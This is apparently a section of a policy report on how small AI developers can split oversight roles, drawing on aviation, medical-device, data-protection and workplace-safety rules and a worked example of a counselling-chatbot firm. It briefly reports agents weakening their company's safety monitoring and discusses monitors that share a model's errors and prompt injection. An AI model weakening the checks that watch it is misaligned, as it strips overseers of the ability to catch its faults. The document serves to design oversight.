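A person who holds several management posts at an airline must be as competent in each area as someone who held only that post, and must have enough time for all of them. The airline must also arrange cover for absences. A manager cannot normally hold a post at a second airline unless the authorities agree, so sharing a manager is harder than sharing a data protection officer. The smallest airline that EASA considers possible has one person holding all the management posts and an independent person to do the audits.

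An airline also needs a compliance monitoring manager, who arranges checks on whether it follows the rules and its own procedures. This manager normally may not run any of the four areas. In a simple operation, EASA lets the accountable manager, who heads the airline, take the job if competent. Even then, the people who carry out an audit or inspection may not be responsible for the work under review.

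Small airlines do not always get this relief. An airline with more than 20 full-time-equivalent staff counts as complex, and a smaller one can too if its work is risky, for example because it flies offshore or in mountains, or uses several types of aircraft. Under a similar rule for AI, the two people who fine-tune a model on virology papers would not get relief, even though they are the smallest of the hypothetical teams.

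EASA also guards against conflicts of interest when an airline hires another company to manage the airworthiness of its aircraft. The airline's manager who supervises that contract should not be an employee of the contractor. A small AI developer that buys its safety tests from a consultancy could apply the same rule by having someone other than the consultancy's staff decide whether the tests were good enough.

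Most of these details are "acceptable means of compliance", which EASA describes as one way, but not the only way, to meet a legal requirement. The description of the one-person airline is guidance. An airline could therefore propose a different structure, much as an AI company can under the EU Code.

### Comparison of the rules

The table lists the separations that the rules themselves make, so an employer may have further duties under national law.

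| Field | One person may combine | Must stay separate | Size limit | Compensating condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU workplace safety | Running the firm and its safety work | Workers' appeals to the authority | Each member state decides | Competence, consultation of workers and state supervision |
| German owner model | Running the firm, assessing its risks and deciding when to get help | Workers' appeals to the authority | 50 staff, or 30 in some riskier industries | 9 or 21 hours of training, refresher courses and records |
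| Japanese promoters | Safety work and an ordinary job | No specific rule | 10 to 49 workers | Experience or a short course, with free outside advice |
| Data protection | The officer's post and other work, or the same post at several companies | Deciding why and how to process data | None | No instructions, no dismissal for doing the job, and direct access to top management |
| Medical devices | The compliance post and other jobs at the maker | The compliance posts of a maker and its EU representative | Small enterprises may use an outside expert | Full qualifications, guaranteed availability, and notified bodies for riskier devices |
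| Small airlines | All four management posts, and organising the compliance checks | Auditing one's own work | 20 full-time staff for organising the checks, fewer if the work is risky | Competence in every post, enough time, and independent audits |

### Whether the rules share a pattern

All of these rules let one person hold several operational jobs, but only the aviation and data protection rules clearly restrict people from judging their own decisions. In aviation, someone can run everything except the audit of their own work. A data protection officer can do almost any other job that does not involve deciding how to use the data. The medical device rules restrict self-review only partly. The manufacturer's expert and its representative's expert must be different people, but the same person can design and verify a device.

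Workplace safety law fits the pattern least. Under Germany's owner model, the business owner organises the work, assesses its dangers and judges whether that assessment needs a specialist. This is only a partial exception, because inspectors can examine the records, workers can complain and the owner can lose the right to use the model.

The rules may differ because different people are at risk. A joiner works beside the people at risk and can see most of what threatens them. Patients, passengers and people whose data a company holds are usually outsiders who can't inspect what the company does, so they depend more on someone else to check it. If this is the reason, the rules for airlines and device makers are a better guide for AI developers than the rules for joiners.

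Another possible reason is that there are far fewer small airlines than shops and workshops, so a country can more easily require an independent auditor for each one. By that reasoning, lawmakers could require outside review of the few small teams that train powerful models, but not of every company that adds a chatbot to its website. Both explanations are inferences from the rules, and both may be true.

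Where the rules in these fields require separation, small firms have cheaper ways to comply. Companies can share a data protection officer, a device maker can hire its expert by contract, and a one-person airline can bring in an auditor. The EU Code is looser for small AI developers in one respect, because their executives may assess their own work for the board, whereas EASA would want someone else to do the audit.

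The separate roles are still not fully independent, because the company pays the data protection officer, the compliance expert and usually the auditor. The rules stop these people from reviewing some of their own decisions, and some rules protect them from dismissal. But a one-person airline can still choose a lenient auditor, as the plants in Gujarat could.

A rule's existence also does not show that it works. European airlines have independent audits, but they also have licensed pilots, certified aircraft and accident investigators, so their safety record cannot show how much the audits contribute at a company with one plane. The European Commission concluded that its medical device rules had strengthened safety and performance at a high and often disproportionate cost. That conclusion covers the regulations as a whole, so it does not show whether devices are safer when the compliance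 expert is someone other than the designer.

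## Getting capacity from outside: advisers, shared services and automated tools

Small AI developers can buy in some of the skills they lack, as small airlines and device makers do. But research on workplace safety suggests that small firms often don't get outside help, and that those that do act on only part of the advice.

### How safety programmes reach small firms

The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a US government research institute, cannot visit millions of small firms and has no power to fine them. It tries to reach them through intermediaries, outside bodies such as trade associations, insurers and equipment suppliers that already deal with small firms. Sinclair, Cunningham and Schulte (2013), in *A Model for Occupational Safety and Health Intervention Diffusion to Small Businesses*, divide the process into eight steps:

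1. A central body, such as NIOSH, finds out what small firms need and which organisations serve them.
2. It learns what these organisations think of safety work.
3. It decides what to tell them and how.
4. It persuades them to offer safety help.
5. Each intermediary finds out what its own small firms think of safety.
6. It chooses or adapts a service and a way to advertise it.
7. It delivers the service.
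8. The firms use it to remove hazards.

The model assumes that everyone involved must gain something. A trade association will offer a safety course if it expects the course to attract members, and an owner will send someone if the course seems worth losing half a day's work.

No one is protected until the last step is complete. If each of the eight steps had an independent 80% chance of success, the whole chain would work only 17% of the time.

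### Where the chain breaks

In Cunningham and Sinclair (2015), *Application of a model for delivering occupational safety and health*, two NIOSH researchers describe their own attempts to use the model. One was a half-day course in Kentucky on preventing trench collapses. The state safety agency, a trade association and a trench equipment supplier ran it and charged $25 to $40 a person. They sent about 43,600 notices, which brought in 33 people from 13 firms with fewer than 50 employees.

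The three organisations differed greatly in how many people they had to contact for each person who came.

| Who sent the notice | Recipients | Small-firm attendees who heard of the course this way | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment supplier | 600 | 6 | 1% |
| Trade association | 3,000 | 6 | 0.2% |
| State safety agency | 40,000 | 6 | 0.015% |

The supplier's notices were more than 60 times as effective as the agency's emails. The exact ratio is unreliable because each group had only six people, and the supplier's customers were more likely to dig trenches than the average person on a government mailing list. Still, an organisation that deals with firms over the hazard seems well placed to reach them. For AI developers, that might be the platform where they download a base model or the company that rents them chips.

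After the course, 58 of the 69 people who answered a questionnaire said they were likely or certain to apply what they had learned, but nobody checked whether they did. A better sign of success is that six months later the supplier and the trade association dug a practice trench in a hotel lawn and repeated the course without NIOSH.

A similar project for boat repairers in Florida failed at step 4. NIOSH had interviewed contractors about their needs, and a trade association with about 800 members had agreed to pay the trainers. Two months before the course, the association got a new director, who cancelled the training because a member had once had a bad experience with NIOSH. Cunningham and Sinclair suspect that the member had confused NIOSH with the safety regulator.

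In Ohio, three chambers of commerce with 934 members between them offered a $50 workshop on basic safety rules. Only 26 employers came, 20 of them small. The chambers could organise a single event, but they would have needed outside experts nearby to keep offering help.

Staff turnover also caused problems in a later project, in which Cunningham and colleagues studied advisers to 50 small businesses. One health department employee built relationships with owners and then left, and the owners did not know the colleague who called next. The advisers had more success with childcare centres, where the health department already had contacts and did not have to hand them over.

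Payments did little to interest owners, although the advisers had expected money to matter most. Owners responded better when neighbouring businesses met as a group, because they understood one another's explanations more easily than the experts'. These are the impressions of 11 advisers who were themselves paid to take part. Many of the owners doubted that they would continue the health programmes afterwards, mainly for lack of money and time.

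### Discounts, websites and paid advice

From April 2006, New Zealand's public accident insurer, ACC, offered small employers and self-employed people in dangerous industries a 10% discount on their levies if they put a workplace safety plan in place. More than 180,000 small businesses could apply, according to Building Today's *Small construction businesses eligible for ACC discount*.

In farming, ACC relied on intermediaries to promote the scheme. These intermediaries changed it to suit their own business interests and their ideas of what farmers wanted, and added recruitment methods that ACC had not planned. Different intermediaries reached different groups of farmers, but the scheme's overall reach remained limited. This evidence comes from interviews and documents, so it does not show whether the farms became safer. In April 2017, ACC announced that it would stop offering the discount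 (Howard, 2017).

A discount can also be too small to change much. If an AI developer pays €10,000 a year for liability insurance, a 10% discount would save €1,000, enough for about 17 hours of staff time at €60 an hour.

Publishing advice costs less than paying firms to take it, but someone still has to tell them about it. A Japanese research group put examples of good workplace health practice on a website, which had only 234 visits in five months. Imai, Nishikido and colleagues then asked 33 organisations and professionals, including tax accountants, insurers and employment-law advisers, to send the link to the small firms they worked with. Over the next five months, the site had 1,793 visits, nearly eight times as many (*Promoting occupational health information in small and medium-sized enterprises in Japan*, 2025).

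That is about 54 visits for each organisation that helped, and some of the visitors may have been the organisations' own staff. The study also had no comparison group. The timing supports the researchers' explanation, since visits jumped to between 50 and 100 a day just after some of the messages went out. But website visits don't show that workshops became safer.

Few small firms will pay the full price for advice. Hasle and Refslund's *Intermediaries supporting OHS improvements in small businesses* draws on workshops, interviews and case studies of 162 small firms in nine European countries. In Denmark and the UK, where buying safety advice is optional, small firms seldom do so. Advisers reach far more small firms in Germany and France, where the law requires firms to use such services and insurance premiums sometimes cover the cost.

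Where advice is compulsory, advisers often provide only a minimal service to keep their costs down, and many owners are content with that because they mainly want to avoid trouble with the authorities. Participants in all nine countries agreed that every other kind of help depended on inspection, because the risk of a penalty gives owners a reason to look for an adviser.

Some suppliers reduce a hazard without needing the owner's attention. Hasle and Refslund mention lighter bags of flour, which put less strain on bakers' backs. Similarly, the maker of a base model could include a good safety filter that is on by default, which would help even developers who never read any advice.

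### Advice with and without the power to penalise

In Spain, some regional safety officials can only advise firms, while others can also start penalty proceedings. Soriano-Serrano, Carrillo-Castrillo and colleagues (2020), in *The Impact of Enforcement Capabilities on the Effectiveness of Public Assessment*, compared the two kinds of official at olive mills with fewer than 50 workers in the province of Jaén. They chose the mills for each group at random. Both kinds had the same training, looked for the same 31 common risks and gave the mills up to six months to correct any they found.

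| | Officials who could start a penalty procedure | Officials who could only advise |
|---|---|---|
| Mills visited | 43 | 72 |
| Risks found | 463 | 912 |
| Risks corrected | 379 (82%) | 229 (25%) |

The gap was especially wide for fire safety, where mills corrected 85% of the risks when the official could penalise them and 19% when the official could not.

Every mill in the study had a visit of some kind, so the study cannot show how many faults the owners would have corrected without one. The officials also judged the results of their own visits. Some of the figures conflict too. The paper says the average number of risks at mills that received only advice fell from 12.7 before the visit to 7.4 afterwards, which is a fall of 42%, not 25%. Even if 42% is right, officials with the power to penalise got about twice that share of the risks corrected.

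The researchers counted hazards, not injuries. However, they cite a literature review that found strong evidence that inspections with penalties reduce injuries, but no such effect from advisory visits.

An outside evaluator's report is closer to advice than to enforcement unless someone can make the AI developer act on it. A small developer could give the report more force by promising customers in their contracts that it will repair any severe fault within 30 days or suspend the service. Customers would then have the right to insist that it do so, even without a regulator overseeing the developer.

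### Sweden's regional safety representatives

Advisers and inspectors mostly deal with the owner, but in Sweden the employees of small firms also have outside representatives. Trade unions appoint regional safety representatives, who can inspect small and medium-sized workplaces, and the government pays part of the cost, according to OSHwiki.

In Sweden, unions normally appoint a regional safety representative where employees have no local one. According to the Swedish Work Environment Authority's *Safety representatives*, the regional representative has authority at a workplace only if the union has at least one member there, and has no right of access to a workplace with its own safety committee. Larger firms usually have such a committee.

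If the eight-worker joinery were in Sweden, an employee could tell the regional safety representative that the owner kept putting off the new dust filter. The regional representative does not depend on the owner for a salary or promotion, and so could raise the matter from a stronger position than a local safety representative, whom the owner employs.

*Worker representation on health and safety in small enterprises* (1998), which reports an evaluation, calls the system a rare example of an effective strategy for preventing harm in small firms. Frick (2009), in *Health and Safety Representation in Small Firms*, describes it as a success since the mid-1970s that political and labour-market changes now threaten. If union membership fell, for example, more workplaces would lack the one member a representative needs.

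Much of this support comes from a small group. Frick also co-wrote *Trade union initiatives to support improved safety and health* (Walters, Frick and Wadsworth, 2018), which compares similar union agents in four EU countries. A Spanish trade union institute led that project. Reaching small workplaces is an achievement, but it does not by itself prove that injuries fell.

Swedish employers' organisations have objected that the representatives are not neutral, because a union may use safety visits to recruit members or press other demands. They have also opposed giving representatives access to workplaces where the union has no members. The objection about neutrality has some force, since the representatives are independent of the owner but not of the union. But the union's other interests rarely give it a reason to overlook a hazard, whereas the main danger with a checker whom the owner pays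 is that they will overlook one.

Small AI developers could share a similar representative, although few probably have union members. An industry body could appoint someone to spend two days each quarter at each company, talking to staff in private. With 220 working days a year, one person could cover 27 companies. If the post cost €100,000 a year, each company would pay about €3,700. The representative would need a duty of confidentiality, since some of the companies would compete with each other, and a fixed term, so that an annoyed founder could not have them replaced.

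This would be most useful in a company of six whose founders are its only directors, because the only people inside the company staff can go to are the ones they might want to complain about.

### Advice, delivery and independent checking

A company that hires "a safety consultant" may be buying any of three services, and it can easily mistake one for another.

| Service | Example at the company that serves pharmacists | What the company still lacks |
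|---|---|---|
| Advice | A hospital pharmacist suggests testing doses for children | Someone to write and run the tests |
| Doing the work | A contractor builds a filter that blocks unsafe doses | Evidence from someone else that the filter works |
| Independent checking | An evaluator tries to get unsafe doses past the filter and reports to a director | Someone to repair the faults |

A contractor who designs a filter should not certify it. Although the contractor works outside the company, they would be reviewing their own work, and a bad result could lose them the next contract. They should test the filter as they build it, but those tests are part of the building work. Someone who had no part in the design should do the final check.

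Advice is harder to classify, because some advisers shape the work more than others. A lawyer who explained what the AI Act requires could reasonably check later whether the technical file contains it. But a hospital pharmacist who chose which hazards to test should not judge whether the list was complete, since they would probably miss the same hazards again.

The Spanish officials faced a milder form of the same conflict. They pointed out hazards and then checked the repairs, but the mill designed and made those repairs. An official who had designed a machine guard would find it harder to say that it was inadequate.

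A small company can have a separate evaluator test a contractor's work at modest extra cost. It will be tempted to buy everything from one supplier, since a second one has to learn how the system works. But if the contractor spends ten days on the filter and the evaluator needs one day to learn the system and two to test it, the company pays for 13 days, compared with 12 if the contractor also did the testing.

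Hiring outsiders to set up a system can also leave a company unable to maintain it. The practitioner who estimated the set-up time for compliance monitoring describes organisations that hired an AI specialist on a six-month contract to get a high-risk system running. They found this cost-effective, but after the specialist left, the remaining staff had difficulty noticing when the system behaved strangely. When they did notice, they could not explain the fault or correct it.

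This is one person's experience, with no count of how often it happened. It fits the warning from Sinclair and colleagues that small firms may rely so heavily on outsiders that they give up their own responsibility for safety. A developer can guard against this by having the specialist plant 20 faults in the last month of the contract. If the staff find only five, they need more training or a continuing service before the specialist leaves.

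### Outside services for a small AI developer

The table lists the main sources of help in late 2026 and the kind of service each provides. The euro amounts are illustrative, based on an assumed specialist rate of €150 an hour.

| Source | Kind of service | Price and access | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluator | Independent checking of the model | About €24,000 for 20 working days | The developer usually chooses and pays the evaluator |
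| Government institute | Checking of selected models, and free tools | The institute chooses which models to test | It concentrates on the most capable models |
| EU regulatory sandbox | Advice and supervised testing | Free for SMEs, apart from exceptional costs | The authority has to accept the project |
| Open-source test suite | A tool for the developer's own tests | Free software, plus staff time and computing | The developer is still checking its own work |
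| Auditor | Independent checking of procedures | About €2,400 for a two-day governance audit | It does not show that the model is safe |
| Insurer | A financial incentive, sometimes with advice | The insurer sets the premium and conditions | Its losses stop at the policy limit |

**Outside evaluators.** The EU Code suggests 20 working days for evaluating most risks. A developer that needed a separate specialist for that long for each of the Code's four compulsory risks would pay about €96,000. The twelve researchers with a rich backer may be able to afford that, but the two people who fine-tune a model on virology papers could not. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) notes that a single red-teaming exercise can take hundreds of hours and several outside experts.

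Sharing a specialist would help more with availability than with price. A virologist who needs 20 days to test each model could test about 11 models a year, so 11 small developers together could keep a virologist busy full-time, which none of them could do alone.

Gipiškis and colleagues also argue that a small company whose models pose no systemic risk may gain too little from outside help to justify the cost. This argument is sensible for a tool that summarises meetings but less convincing for the virology model, which would probably fall below compute thresholds.

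Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have tested leading companies' models before release. A small developer cannot count on such a test, even if it works in a dangerous field. It can use Inspect, the UK institute's free testing software, but its own staff have to choose the tests and interpret the results.

**EU sandboxes.** The AI Act lets SMEs use national sandboxes free of charge, apart from exceptional costs. A company that keeps to the agreed plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith is protected from administrative fines under the Act, but is still liable for any harm to others. Afterwards the authority writes an exit report, which the company can use as evidence that it complies with the Act.

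The authority's staff do not depend on the company for their pay, so they are more independent than an evaluator the company hires. But a sandbox mixes advice with checking, and officials who spent months guiding a design may find it awkward to conclude that it is unsafe. Ideally, a different official should write the report.

The EU also co-funds regional digital innovation hubs, which advise small companies, and facilities for testing AI in fields such as health and farming. The pharmacists' company could try the health facility, where staff are more likely to understand drug doses than staff at a general AI consultancy.

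**Open-source test suites.** A developer that runs an open-weight model has to choose and install its own safety filters, whereas access to a closed model over the internet usually includes some. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) reports on a meeting of more than 45 experts who mapped the free safety tools available. They found that many tools duplicated one another or did not work together, which adds to the time a developer spends on safety. They also found few tests for languages other than English or for images and sound, and few defences for AI agents against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a document or web page that the agent reads.

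Mozilla and Columbia University, which both promote openness in AI, paid for the meeting, so the participants' favourable view of open tools is unsurprising. This also makes their list of gaps in those tools more persuasive. Some of the gaps may have closed since 2025, but a small developer that fine-tunes a model to write in Icelandic should still check whether any safety test exists in Icelandic before relying on an English one.

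Gipiškis and colleagues suggest that a public institution could host a suite of tests, and the computers to run them, for anyone to use free. This would remove much of the fixed cost. Published questions can end up in training data, however, allowing a model to pass from memory. The institution could prevent this by keeping some questions secret and running them itself, which would also provide a simple kind of independent check.

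An insurer can collect claims from hundreds of companies, so it may notice a common fault that no single company could detect from its own short record.

Insurance works less well for catastrophes. If a policy pays at most €5 million, the insurer loses the same amount from a €5 million accident as from a €5 billion one. So the insurer has good reason to ask whether a model gives wrong drug doses, but much less reason to pay for testing whether it has dangerous virology knowledge.

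### AI systems as testers, writers and monitors

Automated tools can do some oversight work that a small team would not have time for. At the pharmacists' company, an AI system could rewrite each of the 500 dangerous drug pairs in 20 ways and grade the model's 10,000 replies. A person spending one minute on each reply would need 167 hours, or about a month of full-time work. An AI system can also draft technical documents for a person to correct, as in LAIG, and compare the documents with the code.

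Automated tools also help with monitoring, because software can read every answer, while a person could only sample a few. But serious errors are rare. In the pharmacists' example, there is about one every 100 days, among 100,000 answers. If the monitor catches 90% of dangerous answers and mistakenly flags 1% of safe ones, then over those 100 days it would probably flag the one dangerous answer, along with about 1,000 safe ones.

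At three minutes each, the alarms would take half an hour a day to review. That is manageable, but an employee who has dismissed 600 false alarms in a row may well dismiss the real one. If the company tuned the monitor to flag only 0.1% of safe answers, it would raise about 100 false alarms for each dangerous answer, but it would probably miss more of the dangerous ones. The company has to choose this setting deliberately, ideally with someone other than the engineer who reads the alarms.

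An AI agent with access to a company's code may also be able to change the tools that monitor it. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring. A small developer that lets an agent maintain its software should deny the agent permission to edit the monitor, its settings or its logs. This takes an afternoon to set up and needs no extra staff.

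### When the checker makes the same mistakes

Using one language model to check another is only worthwhile if the two tend to make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) examined more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a CV-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had chosen independently among three equally tempting wrong answers, they would have agreed only a third of the time.

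Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. But the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across companies and architectures. A developer that buys its monitor from another supplier therefore gets less independence than it might expect.

The 60% figure measures how often the models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It differs from the correlation *r* in the formula for two checkers, which describes how often they are wrong on the same questions. Some of the agreement may come from the test itself, since one wrong answer often looks more plausible than the rest. The finding still gives a small developer good reason to doubt that *r* is zero for its own model and monitor.

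The risk is greatest when the grader and the model it grades come from the same base model. Suppose the pharmacists' company fine-tunes an open-weight model that has learned an outdated dose for a blood thinner, then uses the original model to grade the answers. The grader has learned the same outdated dose, so it marks the answer correct. Gipiškis and colleagues warn that many systems built on a few base models could all fail in the same way. Similarly, if a hundred small developers relied on the same free grader, they would all miss the errors it misses.

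Checks of a different kind are more likely to catch such errors. Simple software can compare every dose with an official reference table and flag a wrong number, however plausible it looks. The software cannot judge advice that contains no numbers, so the company could also pay a pharmacist to read 50 random answers a month, which would take less than two hours at two minutes each. A sample that small will almost never contain the one answer in 100,000 that is dangerously wrong, but it can reveal common faults, such as an outdated recommendation repeated every week.

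The company can also measure how much its monitor adds. The test should include real mistakes the model has made, not only invented ones. A monitor might catch 90 of 100 invented errors because they are obvious, but only 12 of 30 real ones (40%) because it is prone to the same mistakes as the model. The 40% would then be the better guide to how the monitor will perform in use.

An automated monitor is still self-review if the engineer who trained the model also picks the grader, writes its instructions, sets its threshold and clears its alarms. An outside reviewer who can choose their own sample from the raw logs could at least see what the monitor missed.

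## Sorting the oversight functions of a small AI developer

A small developer can pay outsiders for only some of its oversight, so it has to decide which of the nine functions need them most. No study has compared AI developers that divide these functions differently. The sorting below is therefore an inference from research in other fields, existing rules and reasoning.

### Four questions about each function

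Four questions help to show whether one person can hold a function alongside another job:

- Would the person be judging their own work, or profit from a particular answer?
- Could an outsider find an error afterwards?
- How much harm could an error do, and could the company undo it?
- Would both jobs need the person at the same moment?

A small AI developer can give one person two oversight functions if that person would neither judge their own work nor profit from what they decide. If they would do either, combining the functions is still reasonable as long as an outsider can find an error in time to limit the harm. A function needs independence if nobody can check it later, or if it is itself the later check. The case for independence is stronger when the harm would be severe and permanent. If the only problem is that both functions may need the person at the same time, a deputy is enough.

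The table gives the answers for a company that runs its model on its own servers and lets one employee combine each function with product work.

| Function | Own work or profit? | Can an outsider check later? | Result of a bad error | Clash of timing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release decision | Yes | Partly, from the records | A dangerous model reaches users | Rarely |
| Testing for hazards | Yes, if the tester trained the model | Yes, by repeating the tests | A danger goes unnoticed | Yes, before a release |
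| Building safeguards | No, because building is not judging | Yes, by attacking them | Harm until someone repairs the safeguard | Sometimes |
| Security | Partly, because the person controls their own access | Partly, from the access logs | Thieves keep the weights for good | Yes, during an attack |
| Monitoring and incident response | Yes, if it exposes the person's own faults | Yes, if the raw logs survive | Harm grows by the hour | Yes, at any time |
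| Documentation | Slightly | Yes, by comparing it with the code and test logs | The company corrects the file | Rarely |
| Challenge | Yes, if the challenger made the plan | No, because the decision has passed | A bad plan goes ahead | Yes, near a deadline |
| Audit | Yes, if the auditor did the work | Only with a second audit | Faults last for years | Rarely |
| Channel for staff concerns | Yes, if the complaint is about the recipient | No, because outsiders never hear of it | A known danger stays hidden | Rarely |

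A little evidence about self-assessment comes from the AI industry. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) compared 186 reports that developers published with their models with 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. They scored each from 0 to 3 for how much detail it gave on subjects such as bias and privacy. Developers' own reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations averaged 2.64. One developer told them that evaluations are often run only if they help to sell the product, affect business figures or are legally required.

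The gap probably exaggerates the benefit of independence. The researchers found the outside papers by searching for evaluations of these subjects, which a developer's report on a model's general abilities may leave out. The scores also measure how detailed an evaluation is, not whether it is sound.

### The verdicts

In the next table, "moderate" evidence means researchers have measured an effect in another field, and "weak" evidence means the verdict relies on existing rules, opinion or reasoning. No verdict has strong evidence.

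| Function | Verdict | Reason | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release decision | Combine with conditions | The person with authority to decide usually profits from a release, so someone else must be able to delay it | Weak |
| Testing for hazards | Combine with conditions | The builder knows where to look but has blind spots, so the company must set the pass mark first and have someone else repeat a sample | Moderate: repeat measurements were part of the Gujarat reform |
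| Building safeguards | Combine | It needs the same knowledge as testing, and tests reveal failures | Weak |
| Security | Combine with conditions | An engineer can run it if a second person reads the access logs | Weak |
| Monitoring and incident response | Combine with conditions | It needs a deputy, and someone else must sample the raw logs | Weak |
| Documentation | Combine | Others can easily check it later | Weak: medical device rules allow it |
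| Challenge | Keep independent | It has to come before the decision, from someone with different assumptions | Weak |
| Audit | Keep independent | The conditions on the other functions are worth little if nobody checks them | Moderate: Gujarat and the factory audits |
| Channel for staff concerns | Keep independent | The complaint may be about the person who would receive it | Weak: the Swedish representatives |

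One outsider can both challenge release decisions and receive staff concerns, because neither role involves judging the other. The auditor should be a different person, because part of the auditor's job is to check whether anyone challenged the release.

### A firm of thirty

Suppose a firm of 30 people fine-tunes an open-weight model to talk with university students about stress and study problems. It keeps the model on its own servers and sells access to universities. When a student may be in danger, the model should pass the conversation to a human counsellor. The firm releases four versions a year.

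| Function | Person | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Release decision | Marta, chief executive | 40 |
| Testing for hazards | Ines, engineer, with paid graders | 520 |
| Building safeguards | Ines | 400 |
| Security | Tomas, who trains the model; Ruth reads the access logs | 250 |
| Monitoring and incident response | Piet, head of customer support; Tomas is his deputy | 500 |
| Documentation | Ruth, lawyer | 350 |
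| Challenge | Farah, an outside psychologist who has tested language models | 64 |
| Audit | An outside auditor | 16 |
| Channel for staff concerns | Helen, a director with no shares and no other job at the firm | 20 |

The employees' share of the oversight work is 2,060 hours, about 4% of the firm's working time. The three independent functions take 100 hours, which would cost €15,000 at €150 an hour. Owen, the head of product, holds none of the nine functions.

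These hours are assumptions, but the figure for testing can be compared with a published one. *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (2026) reports that a safety evaluation of mental-health conversations took 218 hours of human work, including writing a manual and training the reviewers. The firm allows 220 hours for its first test of the year and 100 for each of the other three, which can reuse the manual.

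Ines pays counsellors to grade the conversations because an AI grader may give higher scores to models like itself. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), four models from different companies answered medical questions and graded the answers. GPT-5.5 moved from third place to second when it was the only judge. The test had just 50 cases and one model per company, so it can't show whether models give higher scores to their maker's products in general or only to a familiar style.

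### One release decision

The firm has promised a new version to a large university by Friday and will owe €5,000 for each week of delay. On Monday, Ines reports on a test of 400 conversations in which the model should have called a counsellor. The firm had decided beforehand to accept a miss rate of at most 2%. The new version missed 11 (2.75%), while the current version had missed 6 (1.5%).

The result is ambiguous. With 11 misses in 400, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 1.5% to 4.9%, so the new version could be as good as the current one or miss three times as often. The graders also disagreed about three of the misses. If those three aren't counted, the new version has 8 misses, exactly 2%, and passes. Such disagreement is normal in this kind of work; in the mental-health study, pairs of trained reviewers agreed on only about 76% of their judgments.

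If 200 conversations a week involve a student in danger, the new version would miss five or six at the measured rate, compared with three for the current version. Releasing it a week early could leave two or three more students without a counsellor. Although the firm could restore the old version within minutes, it could not repeat those conversations.

Farah receives the results at the same time as Marta. She reads the 11 conversations and notices that most of the students hinted at danger without stating it, so Ines has a fault to fix. Farah also asks for another 1,200 test conversations. At five minutes each, grading them takes 100 hours, or about a week for three counsellors. If the miss rate stays at 2.75%, the interval will narrow to between 2.1% and 3.7%, and the firm will know that the version fails. On Friday, Marta gives the university the current version so that its service can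 start on time.

Large developers face similar decisions. In September 2026, OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent in completing tasks. According to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026), the company had to balance this persistence against unauthorised behaviour, and its head of safety systems said the version "didn't quite meet the bar".

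### When the head of product signs off on safety

Now suppose there is no outside reviewer and Owen, the head of product, signs off on safety. The EU Code seems to allow smaller firms this arrangement. Owen will earn a bonus if the contract starts on time. He reads the three disputed conversations, decides that the model handled them acceptably and records a miss rate of 2.0%, so the version passes.

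Owen hasn't lied, and a reasonable person could have graded the conversations the same way. But if the first count had been 8 misses, he probably wouldn't have searched the 392 passes for conversations that should have failed. Marta sees only that the version passed, so she doesn't know the grading involved a judgment call.

Owen could also ask Tomas to retrain the model and hope for a better score. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes widely varying safety results among five models fine-tuned on the same data with the same settings, but with different random starting points. If each new attempt had a 30% chance of passing by luck, three attempts would give Owen a 66% chance of at least one pass. The firm should therefore record every attempt and run a fresh test on the version it chooses.

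This kind of pressure appears to occur in practice. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes pressure on safety teams to narrow their work or approve a model too early so the company can meet a deadline. Professionals interviewed for *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) said leaders often dismiss concerns about biased AI because of the cost of fixing it. Neither source measures how common this is.

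If Ines reported to Owen, objecting could also put her job at risk. A former xAI engineer alleges in a lawsuit that the company fired him shortly before he was due to present safety issues to its leaders, according to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026), though this is only his side of the dispute. A firm can avoid this kind of conflict of interest by having its tester report to the chief executive.

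### An outside reviewer who can delay a release

The firm could instead keep Owen in the safety role but give Farah the power to delay each release once, for up to ten working days, after which the board would decide. Farah would see all 11 conversations, including the three that Owen reclassified, and could insist on the larger test. Owen could still neglect safety work during the rest of the year, so this power would only partly solve the problem of his double role.

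A limited delay has advantages over a veto. If Farah wrongly held up one release a year for the full two weeks, the firm would lose €10,000 in penalties, which is a tolerable cost. Marta also remains responsible for the decision and can't claim the reviewer made it for her.

Farah is not fully independent, because the firm pays her. *FLARE-AI* (2026) describes a range from in-house evaluation to evaluation by contractors to evaluation by independent third parties, and Farah would be in the middle. Brundage and colleagues recommend protecting auditors' independence through disclosure of financial ties, standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods before people move between auditing and industry. A small firm can copy most of this cheaply. Helen could appoint Farah for a fixed two years at a fee that doesn't depend on her conclusions, and Farah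 could agree not to take a job at the firm for a year afterwards.

OpenAI has a similar arrangement on a larger scale. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs its four-person Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI says the committee can delay a release until the company has dealt with safety concerns. But O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*, reports that Kolter would not say whether it had ever halted a release. So someone with another full-time job can hold this power, but it is unclear whether the power has changed any decision. A small firm could avoid this uncertainty by having its reviewer tell the board each year which releases they delayed and why.

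Board committees responsible for risk were rare among large developers too. When Stelling and colleagues graded twelve companies' safety frameworks, only OpenAI and Naver scored above 25% for having one.

### A firm of five

If two founders, two engineers and a salesperson sold the same product, 2,060 hours of oversight would take 24% of their working time. They would have to reduce the work, for example by offering the service in one language and releasing two versions a year. The engineers could test each other's models, although they would probably share some blind spots. If nobody could respond at night, the firm could send night-time conversations straight to a university's helpline.

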